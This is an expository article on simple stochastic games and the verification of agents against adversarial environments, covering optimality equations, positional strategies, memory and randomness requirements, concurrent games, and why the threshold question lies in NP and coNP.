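# Simple Stochastic Games and the Verification of Agents Against Adversarial Environments

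## What is a simple stochastic game, and what does it say about an agent?

A simple stochastic game is a mathematical model of an agent that tries to reach a goal while an opponent tries to stop it and chance decides part of what happens. The two players move a token through a finite graph. The value of the game is the highest probability of reaching the goal that the agent can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. Computer scientists use the model to verify systems. In that setting the opponent is usually called the environment, and it represents whatever surrounds the system and is outside its designer's control, such as users, other programs or a faulty network.

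The model comes from Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). In Shapley's game, both players choose at the same moment, their choices together determine the probabilities of the next state, and the game has some chance of ending at every step. Shapley proved that such a game has a value and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state (*Stochastic game*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's game the first general dynamic model of a game. Games in which the players take turns came later; *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* dates the first work on them to the 1980s and 90s. The simple version is Anne Condon's. In *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992), she kept only turns, fair coins and two final states, and asked whether the first player wins with probability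 above 1/2 when both play their best.

### The model

Every state of the graph belongs to the agent, to the environment or to chance. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2010) call these states controllable, adversarial and stochastic in *Qualitative Reachability in Stochastic BPA Games*. The agent picks which arrow the token follows in its own states, the environment picks in its states, and a fixed probability distribution determines the arrow in chance states. A play is the path the token takes, and it may go on forever. The agent wins if the token ever reaches the goal. Otherwise the environment wins, even if the play never ends. Counting endless plays as wins for the environment causes most of the difficulties later on.

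Definitions of the model vary slightly. Condon's chance states each have two successors, reached with probability 1/2 each. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) has no separate chance states and instead lets each action of a player lead to a probability distribution over next states. The difference is only in how the game is written, because an action with a random result can be drawn as an arrow to a chance state, and fair coin flips can be combined to produce other probabilities. Two flips can produce a probability of 3/4, for example.

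A strategy is a rule that picks a player's next move from the history of play, possibly by a random draw. (The best strategies turn out to need neither the history nor the randomness.) Once the agent has fixed a strategy $\sigma$ and the environment a strategy $\tau$, only chance is left, and the token starting at state $s$ reaches the goal with a definite probability $P_s^{\sigma,\tau}$. The value of $s$ is

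$$\mathrm{val}(s)=\max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau}P_s^{\sigma,\tau}=\min_{\tau}\max_{\sigma}P_s^{\sigma,\tau}.$$

On the left, the agent commits to a strategy first, and the environment, knowing that strategy, picks the reply that is worst for the agent. On the right, the environment commits first. Going first can never help, so the left side is at most the right side. Equality needs a proof, and it can fail in other games. For example, suppose two people each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever has to announce heads or tails in advance loses. In a simple stochastic game, the players take turns and see the whole state, and the order in which they commit to strategies doesn't matter. This follows from a general theorem of Donald Martin, and Brázdil and colleagues give an elementary proof for games about reaching a goal.

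A simple stochastic game without the environment's states is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of planning under uncertainty and of reinforcement learning. In an MDP, the agent has no opponent and looks for the strategy that does best against known odds. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, points out that an MDP also appears whenever the other players use fixed strategies that depend only on the current state, because their moves then behave like chance. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, adds that this reading is correct for an opponent whose strategy is fixed but fails for one that changes its behaviour at the same time as the agent. A hostile environment has no fixed odds for the agent to learn and rely on.

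### The gate game

A small game shows the difference. At the start, the agent can either take a safe route, which leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise to failure, or walk to a gate that the environment controls. The environment then either lets the agent through, in which case the agent reaches the goal with probability 3/4 and otherwise fails, or sends it back to the start to choose again.

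The value of the start is 1/2. The agent can guarantee that much by taking the safe route at once. It cannot guarantee more, because the environment can send it back every time it tries the gate. Against that environment, the agent reaches the goal only if it eventually takes the safe route, and then with probability 1/2.

If a fair coin decides whether the gate opens on each visit, the game becomes an MDP with value 3/4. An agent that keeps returning to the gate eventually gets through, after two visits on average, and then has a 3/4 chance of winning. The value stays 3/4 for any fixed probability of opening above zero, even one in a million, because the agent can keep trying.

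| Agent's strategy | Gate never opens | Fair coin at the gate | Gate always opens | Guaranteed against every environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route at once | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always the gate | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Gate up to three times, then the safe route | 1/2 | 23/32 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The second row is the worrying one. Always walking to the gate is the best possible behaviour against the coin but the worst possible against a hostile gate, because the agent then walks back and forth for ever.

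### The optimality equations

Nobody computes a value by trying out all strategies. The values of neighbouring states constrain each other, and the constraints make a system of equations. Write $x(s)$ for the unknown number at state $s$. The goal has $x=1$, a failure state has $x=0$, and for every other state

$$x(s)=\begin{cases}\max\ x(t)\ \text{over successors } t & \text{if the agent moves at } s,\\ \min\ x(t)\ \text{over successors } t & \text{if the environment moves at } s,\\ \sum_t p(s,t)\,x(t) & \text{if chance moves at } s,\end{cases}$$

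where $p(s,t)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $t$. In the gate game the safe route is worth 1/2 and the far side of the gate 3/4, which leaves two unknowns:

$$x(\text{start})=\max\left(\tfrac12,\ x(\text{gate})\right),\qquad x(\text{gate})=\min\left(\tfrac34,\ x(\text{start})\right).$$

These equations have infinitely many solutions. The first equation forces $x(\text{start})\ge 1/2$. If $x(\text{start})$ were above 3/4, the second equation would put the gate at 3/4, and the first would then bring the start down to 3/4 too. Any value from 1/2 to 3/4 works, provided that both states have it. For example, both states can have the value 0.7 just because the other does, and the equations don't require play from either state to achieve it.

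The value is always the least solution of the equations. Brázdil and colleagues prove this for a much wider class of games, and on a finite graph their argument is short. Raising the numbers on the right-hand side of the equations never lowers the left-hand side, so a least solution, $\mu$, exists. The probabilities the agent can guarantee from each state satisfy the equations, so they are at least $\mu$. For the other direction, let the environment always move to a successor with the smallest $\mu$. Then, whatever the agent does, the probability of reaching the goal from $s$ within $i$ steps is at most $\mu(s)$ for every $i$. This holds for zero steps because the probability is 0 except at the goal, where $\mu$ is 1. It continues to hold with each added step because the agent can only move to states whose $\mu$ is no larger than the present one, the environment's move keeps $\mu$ the same,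 and a chance move keeps it the same on average. Letting $i$ grow extends the bound to the whole play, so the agent can guarantee exactly $\mu$.

The extra solutions come from the loop between the start and the gate, where the players can keep the token forever. Such a set of states is called an end component. Suppose instead that the way back from the gate destroys the agent once in a hundred trips. The second equation becomes $x(\text{gate})=\min(3/4,\ 0.99\,x(\text{start}))$. If the start were worth more than 1/2, it would have to equal the gate, which is worth at most 0.99 times the start. That is impossible, so the start is worth 1/2. With this leak, the gate game is a stopping game, meaning that it ends with probability 1 whatever the players do. As Dieckelmann (2007) explains in *The Complexity of Simple Stochastic Games*, the equations of a stopping game have exactly one solution.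 Shapley's games are all stopping games, since each step may be the last. Condon showed how to add such leaks to any simple stochastic game while changing its values by as little as one likes. Without the leak, a solver that iterates the equations downwards from 1 settles at 3/4 in the gate game.

Knowing the correct values is not always enough to choose an optimal strategy. Dieckelmann claims that a strategy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a successor with the best value. This is true in stopping games, and for the environment in general, but the gate game is a counterexample for the agent. The correct values of the safe route and the gate are both 1/2, so a strategy that keeps walking to the gate forever satisfies this condition at every step. If the gate stays shut, that strategy reaches the goal with probability 0.

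### The verification question

Someone who has to approve a system rarely needs the exact value. They usually need to know whether the agent has a strategy that reaches the goal with probability at least $p$ against every environment. This is the threshold question. On a finite graph, the answer is yes exactly when the value is at least $p$. In the gate game, the answer is yes for $p=0.5$ and no for $p=0.6$.

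Brázdil and colleagues show that either the agent has a strategy that secures $p$, or the environment has a single strategy that keeps every possible agent below $p$. For $p=0.6$, the environment's strategy is the gate that never opens, and an engineer can judge whether that could really happen. The result depends on each state having finitely many successors. They also give a game with infinitely many choices, in which the token moves with probability 1/2 to a state where the agent can bring its chance of winning as close to 1 as it likes without reaching 1, and otherwise to a state where the environment can bring that chance as close to 0 as it likes without reaching 0. The value of this game is 1/2, but the environment can hold any fixed agent strategy below 1/2, and the agent can get above 1/2 against any fixed environment strategy.

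Under the adversarial reading, the verifier needs only a list of the environment's possible moves, not their probabilities. The guarantee then covers environments that choose moves at random or use the full history to choose them. It also covers an opponent that adapts while the agent acts, which Garrido-Merchán considers fatal for the MDP reading. It does not cover moves missing from the list. For example, if the real gate can also lock the agent in, the guarantee of 1/2 no longer holds for an agent that tries the gate first.

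Modelling everything the agent does not control as an adversary is too pessimistic when nothing is hostile. A rusty hinge is not trying to stop the agent, and *A survey of stochastic omega regular games* recommends probabilistic transitions for this kind of uncertain behaviour, which "is not strictly adversarial". The model also treats users who want the agent to succeed as adversaries. The modeller therefore has to decide whether each thing the agent does not control belongs to chance or to the environment, and the two possible mistakes have different consequences. In the gate game, an agent that takes the safe route because it treats a rusty gate as an enemy has a 1/2 chance of success when it could have had 3/4. An agent that treats an enemy as a rusty gate may expect a 3/4 chance and have none.

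Some of the pessimism is still avoidable. The value measures what the agent can guarantee, and several strategies can share the same guarantee, so the value alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. The agent in the third row of the table, which tries the gate three times before giving up, is as safe as the agent that never tries, and against a coin it reaches the goal with probability 23/32, just short of the best possible.

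The difficulty of the threshold question depends on the size of the game, and complexity theory sorts such yes-or-no questions into classes. A question is in P if some algorithm answers it in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every yes instance has a short certificate that a polynomial-time checker can confirm and, as *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026) states, the checker rejects every certificate offered for a no instance. It is in coNP if the same holds with yes and no exchanged. EXPTIME contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input's length, and the hardest of these provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input. Brázdil and colleagues report that when the players also control an unbounded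 stack of symbols, even telling a value of 1 from a value close to 0 is undecidable in general.

With only one player and chance, the threshold question is in P, because linear programming finds the values. Condon showed that with both players it is in NP and in coNP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the two-player question, but Soleymani and Farina (2026) give a quasi-polynomial one in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Its running time on an input of length $n$ is $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c > 1$, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential.

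## Do the best strategies need memory or randomness?

In a simple stochastic game, neither remembering the history of play nor choosing moves at random raises what a player can guarantee. Both players have optimal strategies that are positional, meaning that they always make the same move in a given state. Gimbert and Horn (2009), in *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices*, credit the theorem to work by Shapley (1953), Gillette (1957) and Liggett and Lippman (1969). The theorem reduces the search for an optimal strategy from an infinite set to a finite one. An agent with twenty states and two moves in each has $2^{20}$ positional strategies, about a million, and one of them guarantees as much as any strategy can.

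### Why positional strategies are enough

The argument about the least solution of the optimality equations already proves that the environment needs neither memory nor randomness. In that argument, the environment always moves to a successor with the smallest value, and this choice depends only on the current state.

The same rule with "largest" in place of "smallest" fails for the agent, because it allows the endless walk to the gate. The agent must choose among equally good moves in a way that forces the play to make progress.

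One way is to number the states. Take all states that share one value $v>0$. If $v<1$, give the number 0 to every chance state that can lead to a state of higher value. If $v=1$, give 0 to the goal. Then work in rounds. In round $i$, give the number $i$ to each unnumbered state of this group that meets the condition for its owner:

- an agent state needs at least one move to a numbered state of the group;
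- a chance state needs a positive probability of leading to one;
- an environment state needs all its moves to lead either to numbered states of the group or to states of higher value.

Every state in the group receives a number. Suppose some did not. From these leftover states, chance would always lead to other leftover states, and the environment would always have a move that stays among them. The agent could leave only by moving to a state worth less than $v$, so the environment could keep the token among the leftover states until the agent accepted less than $v$. The leftover states would then not be worth $v$, which contradicts the fact that every state in the group is worth $v$.

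The agent now always moves to a state with the same value and a smaller number. The value of the current state then never falls on average, because the agent's moves preserve it, the environment cannot lower it and chance moves keep its average. With probability 1, the token also ends up either at the goal, which is worth 1, or at a state worth 0. This is because from every state of positive value there is at least some fixed positive probability that each move lowers the number or raises the value until the token reaches the goal, so the token almost surely cannot stay among such states forever without reaching it. The average of the final values is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, and it is at least the value of the starting state.

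In the gate game, the chance state on the safe route gets the number 0, the start gets 1 and the gate gets 2. The agent at the start must move to a state with a smaller number, so it takes the safe route.

In their own proof, Gimbert and Horn rank the chance states from worst to best for the agent. They require the resulting values to agree with the ranking. They also require every chance state to have a positive probability of leading directly to a better region, a condition they call liveness. They give a game in which a ranking meets only the first requirement and produces wrong values. As in the gate game, the mistake is that the agent counts on the environment to pass the token on, although the environment can keep it circling.

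The theorem is only about guarantees. An agent that tries the gate with probability 0.9 on each visit to the start, and otherwise takes the safe route, still guarantees 1/2. If the gate opens with probability 1/2 on each try, this agent succeeds with probability 31/44, about 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the optimal positional strategy. The agent that tries the gate three times gets a similar benefit from memory.

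### What a tester can leave out

If the agent's strategy is fixed and positional, the environment faces an MDP, in which some positional strategy does as much damage as any other strategy. So if the agent reaches the goal with probability at least $p$ against every positional environment, it also does so against every environment that uses memory, randomizes or adapts during play. The tester can find the worst positional environment by linear programming, without checking them one by one.

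This shortcut can miss bugs when the agent has its own memory. Suppose the agent must make one more turn after passing the gate, and a bug makes it turn the wrong way if the gate has sent it back exactly once. A gate that opens on the second visit exposes the bug, but a gate that always opens or never opens does not. Testing positional environments is enough again if the state includes the agent's memory, because the environment can then react to the agent's count of how often it has been sent back.

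### Objectives that run for ever

Many systems have no final goal, and their objectives concern the whole infinite play. With a discounted objective, the agent receives a reward at each step, and the weight of rewards shrinks by a factor below 1 with every step. A mean-payoff objective is the long-run average reward per step. A parity objective gives each state a priority number, and the agent wins if the largest priority seen infinitely often is even. If a server's states have priority 1 while a request is waiting and priority 2 otherwise, the agent wins exactly when no request waits forever.

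Both players have positional optimal strategies for discounted, mean-payoff and parity objectives. These results were proved separately, as Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014) describe in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*. Shapley proved the discounted case in 1953. Gillette's 1957 proof for mean payoff was wrong, and Liggett and Lippman corrected it in 1969. The result for two-player parity games with chance dates from 2003 and 2004.

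Gimbert and Kelmendi find a common reason in two properties of the payoff. A payoff is shift-invariant if changing a finite beginning of the play does not change it. It is submixing if shuffling two plays together never gives more than the better of the two. If both hold, the agent has a positional optimal strategy. Intuitively, an agent that sometimes turns left and sometimes right at the same state produces a shuffle of a "left" play and a "right" play. Because the payoff is submixing, the agent would do at least as well by always turning the same way. Reaching a goal isn't shift-invariant, but a small change to the game makes it so. If the token stays at the goal forever and the agent earns 1 at each step there and 0 elsewhere, the expected mean payoff equals the probability of reaching the goal.

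If both players have positional optimal strategies whenever they play alone against chance, they also have them when they play each other, according to *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences* (2016). To prove that positional optimal strategies exist for two players, it is therefore enough to prove that they exist in MDPs, which is usually much easier.

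### Objectives that need a finite memory

An agent at a crossroads must visit both a left room and a right room again and again. A positional agent always turns the same way, so it fails. An agent with one bit of memory can succeed by recording the last room it visited. An agent that tosses a coin at every visit to the crossroads also succeeds with probability 1, so randomness can replace memory here.

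Conditions like this one can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events over time. Every formula can be translated into a finite automaton that reads the play as it happens and tracks what the formula still requires. If the game's state includes the automaton's state, the formula becomes a parity objective, and positional strategies suffice on the enlarged game. On the original graph, the agent needs as much memory as the automaton has states. A later section explains the translation.

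The best strategies can need a lot of memory. For an agent that has to visit each of $k$ target sets, *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) gives upper bounds of $2^k-1$ memory states for the agent and $\binom{k}{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}$ for the environment. With ten targets, the bounds are 1,023 and 252.

Testing an agent only against positional environments can overstate its guaranteed success rate, because the worst environment may need memory. Suppose the agent must visit rooms A and B. It picks the first room by tossing a coin, and the environment picks the second. If the environment always picks A, or always picks B, the agent succeeds half the time. If the environment remembers the first room and sends the agent back there, the agent never succeeds. Positional tests would therefore give a success rate of 1/2, while the guaranteed rate is 0.

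Results about one player also carry over to two players when strategies use finite memory. *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (2021) shows, for strategies without randomness, that if one memory structure is enough for the agent on every graph when it plays alone, and another is enough for the environment, then the two structures combined are enough when the players play each other. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (Dantam and Mayr, 2026) proves that no similar result holds for randomised strategies. It constructs an objective for which each player alone has an optimal strategy that randomises but needs no memory, yet the agent needs infinite memory when the two play each other, even without chance states.

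### Objectives that need infinite memory

Some objectives that an engineer might well write down also require infinite memory. Suppose that an agent receives a reward of 0 while it waits and −1 for each service trip, that it must make service trips infinitely often, and that its average reward must be at least 0. If it makes trips at any steady rate, the average is negative, and if it stops making them, it breaks the first requirement. It can satisfy both only by leaving longer and longer gaps, for example by making trips at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no finite memory can count gaps that grow without limit. The example combines a parity objective with a mean payoff of at least 0 and involves neither chance nor an opponent.

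The problem is much milder when the average must be strictly above 0. If waiting earns 0.1 per step, the agent can make a trip at random with a small probability at each step and keep a positive average without remembering anything. Dantam and Mayr show that in MDPs the agent always has an optimal strategy that uses randomness but no memory, whereas without randomness it may need exponentially many memory states. Against an opponent, an agent that uses randomness still needs as many memory states as there are even priorities, and that many are always enough.

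Chance states can also raise the memory an agent needs from finite to infinite. An energy objective requires that a running total, such as the charge of a battery, never falls below zero. An agent that must meet an energy and a parity objective together can do so with finite, though possibly exponential, memory if the game has no chance states, but may need infinite memory if it does. *Simple Stochastic Games with Almost-Sure Energy-Parity Objectives are in NP and coNP*, by Mayr, Schewe and colleagues, gives an example. At the main state, the agent can gamble, which adds a unit of energy with probability 2/3 and removes one with probability 1/3, or it can ask the environment for help. The environment then either returns the token with the energy unchanged or adds one unit but makes the play pass through a bad priority, which the agent must see only finitely often.

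The agent wins with probability 1 if it starts with at least 2 units, by gambling whenever it has 3 or more and asking for help at 2. From 3 units, the chance of ever dropping to 2 is 1/2, so the chance of needing help more than $n$ times is at most $(1/2)^n$, and with probability 1 the bad priority stops appearing. This plan requires the agent to know its exact energy, however high it climbs. An agent that only counts up to some limit will repeatedly meet runs of losses too long for it to track, so it must either ask for help infinitely often or risk running out. Even so, Mayr and colleagues show that it is decidable whether the agent wins with probability 1, because the winning strategy alternates between two simpler strategies that each solve an easier problem.

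All of this assumes that the environment's goal is the exact opposite of the agent's. When the two have separate goals, randomness can be unavoidable even if they take turns and see everything. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) cites a discounted game in which each player controls one state with two actions. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, and this game's only equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the state requires both players to randomise.

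### When both players move at once

In concurrent games, the agent and the environment choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice. The coin-matching game of the previous section is the simplest example. A player who chooses heads with probability 1/2 can announce this strategy without helping the opponent, so randomness is generally essential in concurrent games.

Another small game, hide-or-run, shows how far the agent's position can worsen. The agent is hiding behind a bush and wants to get home, and the environment has a single snowball. In each round, the agent hides or runs while the environment waits or throws. The agent gets home if it runs while the environment waits, or if it hides while the environment throws, because the snowball is then gone. It loses if it runs while the environment throws. If it hides and the environment waits, they play another round.

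Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, let the agent run with a small probability $\varepsilon$ in every round. If the environment throws with probability $x$ in every round, the agent's probability $P$ of getting home satisfies

$$P=\varepsilon(1-x)+(1-\varepsilon)x+(1-\varepsilon)(1-x)P,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=1-\frac{x\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+x(1-\varepsilon)}\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon.$$

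Once the agent's strategy is fixed, the environment again faces an MDP, so a more complicated throwing pattern can't do better. The agent can therefore guarantee winning with any probability below 1. The value of the game is 1, but no strategy attains it. If the agent never runs, the environment can wait forever. If the agent runs with positive probability in some round, the environment can throw in the first such round and hit with that probability.

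The result depends on both players choosing at the same time. If the environment saw the agent's choice before making its own, it would throw only at a running agent, and the value would be 0. If the agent saw the environment's choice first, it would get home in one round. A modeler therefore has to know who can observe whom within a single step.

Memory remains unnecessary in concurrent games where the agent tries to reach a goal. For every $\varepsilon>0$, the agent has a strategy within $\varepsilon$ of the value that depends only on the state. Kiefer and colleagues prove that when the agent has an optimal strategy, it has one that depends only on the state. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (2010) notes that the environment always has an optimal strategy of this kind. The value may be irrational.

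Good strategies can need extremely small probabilities. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) measures this by a strategy's patience, which is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability it uses. In hide-or-run, a guarantee of 0.99 requires a patience of 100. A game called Purgatory requires far more. An escapee must guess a hidden number between 1 and $m$ correctly $N$ times in a row. A guess that is too high loses the game, and a guess that is too low sends the escapee back to the beginning. The value is 1, yet for large $N$ even a guarantee of $4m^{-N/2}$ requires a patience of at least $2^{m^{N/3}}$, which is doubly exponential in the number of states. For $m=2$ and $N=60$, the formula gives a guarantee of about four in a billion and a patience of $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$.

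In Purgatory only the escapee has this problem, because any strategy is optimal for the guard. Chatterjee and colleagues then built the Purgatory Duel, in which a coin decides before each attempt who plays the escapee. In this game both players need doubly exponential patience to get close to the value.

### How hard concurrent games are to solve

With patience this large, a single probability may take exponentially many digits to write out, which blocks the usual way of placing a game in NP, guessing a good strategy and checking it. The approximate version of the threshold question is whether the value is at least $\alpha+\varepsilon$ or at most $\alpha-\varepsilon$, given a threshold $\alpha$, an error $\varepsilon$, and the promise that one of the two holds. In *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) recount that a 2004 proof had placed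 this question in NP and coNP but was found in 2008 to be wrong, and they now prove the result. Computing the value to within $\varepsilon$ is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution that can be checked in polynomial time.

The certificate has two parts. The first is a strategy for each player, with every probability written as a short sum of signed powers of two. Only the exponents are written out, so a number such as $2^{-1}-2^{-2^n}$ takes little space. The second part is a lower and an upper bound on what each strategy achieves. The checker takes a discounted version of the game whose values are almost the same, applies the right-hand side of the optimality equations to the bounds once, and confirms that the lower bounds do not fall and the upper bounds do not rise. Bounds that pass must enclose the true result. The hard part of the proof was showing that such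 short bounds always exist, even when the values of different states are almost indistinguishable.

The exact threshold question, which is in NP and coNP for turn-based games, looks harder here. Asadi and Chatterjee show that both the question and its negation reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem between NP and polynomial space. They also show that the threshold question is at least as hard as PosSLP, which asks whether a short program of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive integer. The integer may have exponentially many digits, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for PosSLP. The reduction from PosSLP turns each arithmetic operation into a few game states, and the multiplications use states in which both players randomise. The resulting values can be doubly exponentially close to 1/2, so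 an approximation with a reasonable error may not show which side of 1/2 they are on.

The table lists what the agent needs in the worst case. "Near-optimal" means within any chosen $\varepsilon>0$ of the value.

| Objective | Moves | Memory | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | In turn | None | None |
| Discounted, mean payoff or parity | In turn | None | None |
| Temporal-logic formula | In turn | The states of its parity automaton | None |
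| Visit each of $k$ target sets | In turn | Up to $2^k-1$ states | None |
| Mean payoff above 0, with parity | In turn | One state per even priority; at least exponential without randomness | Saves memory |
| Mean payoff at least 0, with parity | In turn | Infinite, even for one player | Does not replace the memory |
| Energy with parity, no chance states | In turn | Finite, up to exponential | None |
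| Energy with parity, with probability 1 | In turn | Infinite | Does not replace the memory |
| Reach a goal | At once | None | Needed; near-optimal play can take doubly exponential patience, and an optimal strategy may not exist |
| Keep the opponent from a goal | At once | None | Needed; an optimal strategy exists, with up to doubly exponential patience |
| Discounted | At once | None | Needed |
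| Mean payoff | At once | Infinite, even for near-optimal play | Needed |

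## Why is the threshold question in both NP and coNP?

The threshold question is in both NP and coNP because a positional strategy, which lists one move for each state, can certify either answer. If the value of a state is at least $p$, the agent has a positional strategy that guarantees $p$ against every environment, which certifies a yes. If the value is below $p$, the environment has a positional strategy that holds every agent below $p$, which certifies a no. A verifier can check either certificate in polynomial time by fixing the listed moves and solving the remaining MDP with linear programming.

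### The two linear programs

Suppose the verifier fixes the environment's strategy $\tau$. The best that any agent can do against $\tau$ is the solution of

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \textstyle\sum_s x(s)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x(\text{goal})=1,\qquad x(s)\ge 0 \text{ for all } s,\\
& x(s)\ge x(t) && \text{for each successor } t \text{ of an agent state } s,\\
& x(s)=x(\tau(s)) && \text{if the environment moves at } s,\\
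& x(s)=\textstyle\sum_t p(s,t)\,x(t) && \text{if chance moves at } s.
\end{aligned}$$

The constraints require the number at each agent state to be at least that of its best successor, and the minimisation lowers it until the two are equal. The result is the least solution of the optimality equations, which is the value. If the gate never opens, the program gives 1/2 at the start, so the verifier can reject any claim above 1/2.

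If the verifier fixes the agent's strategy $\sigma$ instead, the environment is the one optimising, and the inequalities turn round:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \textstyle\sum_s x(s)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x(\text{goal})=1,\qquad x(\text{failure})=0,\\
& x(s)=x(\sigma(s)) && \text{if the agent moves at } s,\\
& x(s)\le x(t) && \text{for each successor } t \text{ of an environment state } s,\\
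& x(s)=\textstyle\sum_t p(s,t)\,x(t) && \text{if chance moves at } s.
\end{aligned}$$

Dieckelmann gives both programs for simple stochastic games in general, but the second is wrong when play can go on forever. If the agent always walks to the gate, the constraints require the start and the gate to have the same number, which is at most 3/4. The program therefore returns 3/4 for a strategy that guarantees only 0. Maximising finds the greatest solution of the equations, which is sure to be the value only in a stopping game.

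One repair is to set $x(s)=0$ wherever the environment can keep the probability of reaching the goal at 0, as *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) does. A backward search finds these states by elimination. It starts with a set containing only the goal and keeps adding agent states whose chosen move leads into the set, chance states with at least one successor in the set, and environment states with all their successors in the set. The remaining states get 0. For the agent that always walks to the gate, the search never adds the start or the gate, so the program correctly returns 0.

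### Condon's leak

Condon first made the game stopping. In Dieckelmann's account of her construction, a chain of $cn$ coin tosses replaces each arrow, where $n$ is the number of states and $c$ is a constant. At the first heads, the token moves along the original arrow. If every toss comes up tails, which happens with probability $2^{-cn}$, the token goes to failure. Play now ends with probability 1, so both linear programs are correct.

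The leak can only lower values, and Condon showed that it lowers them by at most $2^{(3-c)n}$. This is harmless if the true value cannot be extremely close to the threshold without being equal to it. Once both players have fixed positional strategies, the probabilities of reaching the goal solve a system of $n$ linear equations, so each is a quotient of two determinants. Condon found that with fair coins, each value is a fraction with a denominator of at most $4^n$. Two different such fractions differ by at least $4^{-2n}=2^{-4n}$.

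With $c=9$, the leak lowers the value by at most $2^{-6n}$. Condon asked whether the value is above 1/2. Any value above 1/2 exceeds it by a gap of at least $2^{-4n}$, so the leak cannot bring it down to 1/2. The leak also cannot raise a value that is at most 1/2. To test whether the value is at least 1/2, one lowers the threshold in the leaky game by half the gap, $2^{-4n-1}$. Thresholds with long denominators need a larger $c$. For a game with ten states and sixteen arrows, the gap is about $10^{-12}$, the loss is at most about $10^{-18}$, and the leaky game has 1,450 states. The construction is polynomial, although the probabilities involved are exponentially small.

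For chance states with other probabilities, Bertrand and colleagues bound the denominators by $D^K$, where $D$ is the common denominator of all the probabilities and $K$ is the number of chance states with at least two possible successors. With fair coins this gives $2^K$, which improves on Condon's bound. But their leak, the smaller of 1/4 and $D^{-2K}$, depends only on the chance states and is too large. In a game without chance states, an agent three moves from the goal has value 1, but a leak of 1/4 at each move cuts this to 27/64, below 1/2. The token risks the leak at every move, so the leak must shrink as the number of states grows.

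### Certificates made of numbers

In a stopping game, a list of numbers, one per state, can replace the strategy as the proof. *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming* (Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra) assigns 1 to the goal and 0 to failure. An agent state's number must be at most the largest among its successors, an environment state's at most the smallest, and a chance state's at most the average. A verifier can check these conditions using only comparisons and averages. Numbers that meet them never exceed the states' values, so if some state's number is at least 1/2, the agent can reach the goal from there with probability at least 1/2.

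The game has to be stopping, because in the original gate game, writing 3/4 at both the start and the gate meets every condition even though 3/4 is above the true value. If we reverse all the inequalities, the numbers are never below the values, even if play can go on forever. Writing 1/2 at the start and the gate then proves that no agent can guarantee more than 1/2.

Using exact values as certificates places the threshold question in UP and coUP, a stronger result than NP and coNP. A question is in UP if it has an NP checker that accepts at most one certificate for each input, and in coUP if the same holds for its no instances. Optimal strategies do not give unique certificates, because a game can have many of them. The optimality equations of a stopping game have only one solution, however, so only one list of values can pass the checker, which then compares the relevant value with the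 threshold. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators*, credit this result to work from 2011 and extend it to systems of equations with maxima and minima whose coefficients may be negative, provided that the system meets a similar stopping condition.

Finding the values, as opposed to answering the yes-or-no threshold question, is in the class UEOPL, short for "unique end of potential line". The solution to a problem in this class lies at the end of a single path through a huge set of points. A fast procedure computes the next point from the current one, and an easily computed score rises along the path. The path can be exponentially long, so membership in UEOPL does not give a fast algorithm. Soleymani and Farina report that earlier work by Batziou and colleagues placed in UEOPL the problem of solving $x=f(x)$ for functions $f$ that bring any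 two points closer together and never lower their output when an input rises. The right-hand side of the optimality equations has both properties once every move has a small chance of ending the game.

### What follows from being in both classes

The threshold question is unlikely to be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If it were, every problem in NP would reduce to a question that also has short certificates for "no" answers, and NP would equal coNP. Every logical formula that no assignment of truth values can satisfy would then have a short proof that it can't be satisfied, which few complexity theorists expect. Soleymani and Farina's quasi-polynomial algorithm is further evidence, since NP-hardness would now give every problem in NP such an algorithm.

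Membership in both classes is not known to imply that a problem is in P. The problem of deciding whether a number has a factor below a given bound is also in both, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it on an ordinary computer.

This helps verifiers in practice because only finding the certificate is hard. A developer may spend weeks of computing time on a strategy, and a sceptic can check it without trusting the developer's solver. If a critic claims that no agent can meet the target and produces an environment strategy as evidence, that strategy can be checked in the same way.

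### Restrictions that make the question easy

Without chance states, every value is 0 or 1, and the backward search from the goal finds them all. In this version, the search adds an agent state as soon as one of its successors is in the collection.

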